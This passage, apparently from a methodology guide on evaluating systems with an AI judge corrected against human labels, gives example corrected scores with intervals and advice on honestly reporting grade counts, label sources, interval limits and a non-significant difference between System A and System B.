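| Corrected score | System A: 0.58, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.62 |
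| Corrected difference | A minus B: 0.03, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.07 |

The report should give the number of times people and the judge assigned each grade, since kappa doesn't show whether the judge was stricter or more generous than the people. It should also identify which labels came from people and which came from the model.

The interval reflects the limited number of queries. It assumes the human labels are correct, so it doesn't include disagreement between assessors. The spread of uncorrected scores across variants shows how much the scores depend on wording. After correction, every variant estimates the same human score, so the results should move closer together if the human sample is large enough. In the example, A's lead over B is compatible with no difference, and the report should include this even though most variants rank A first.
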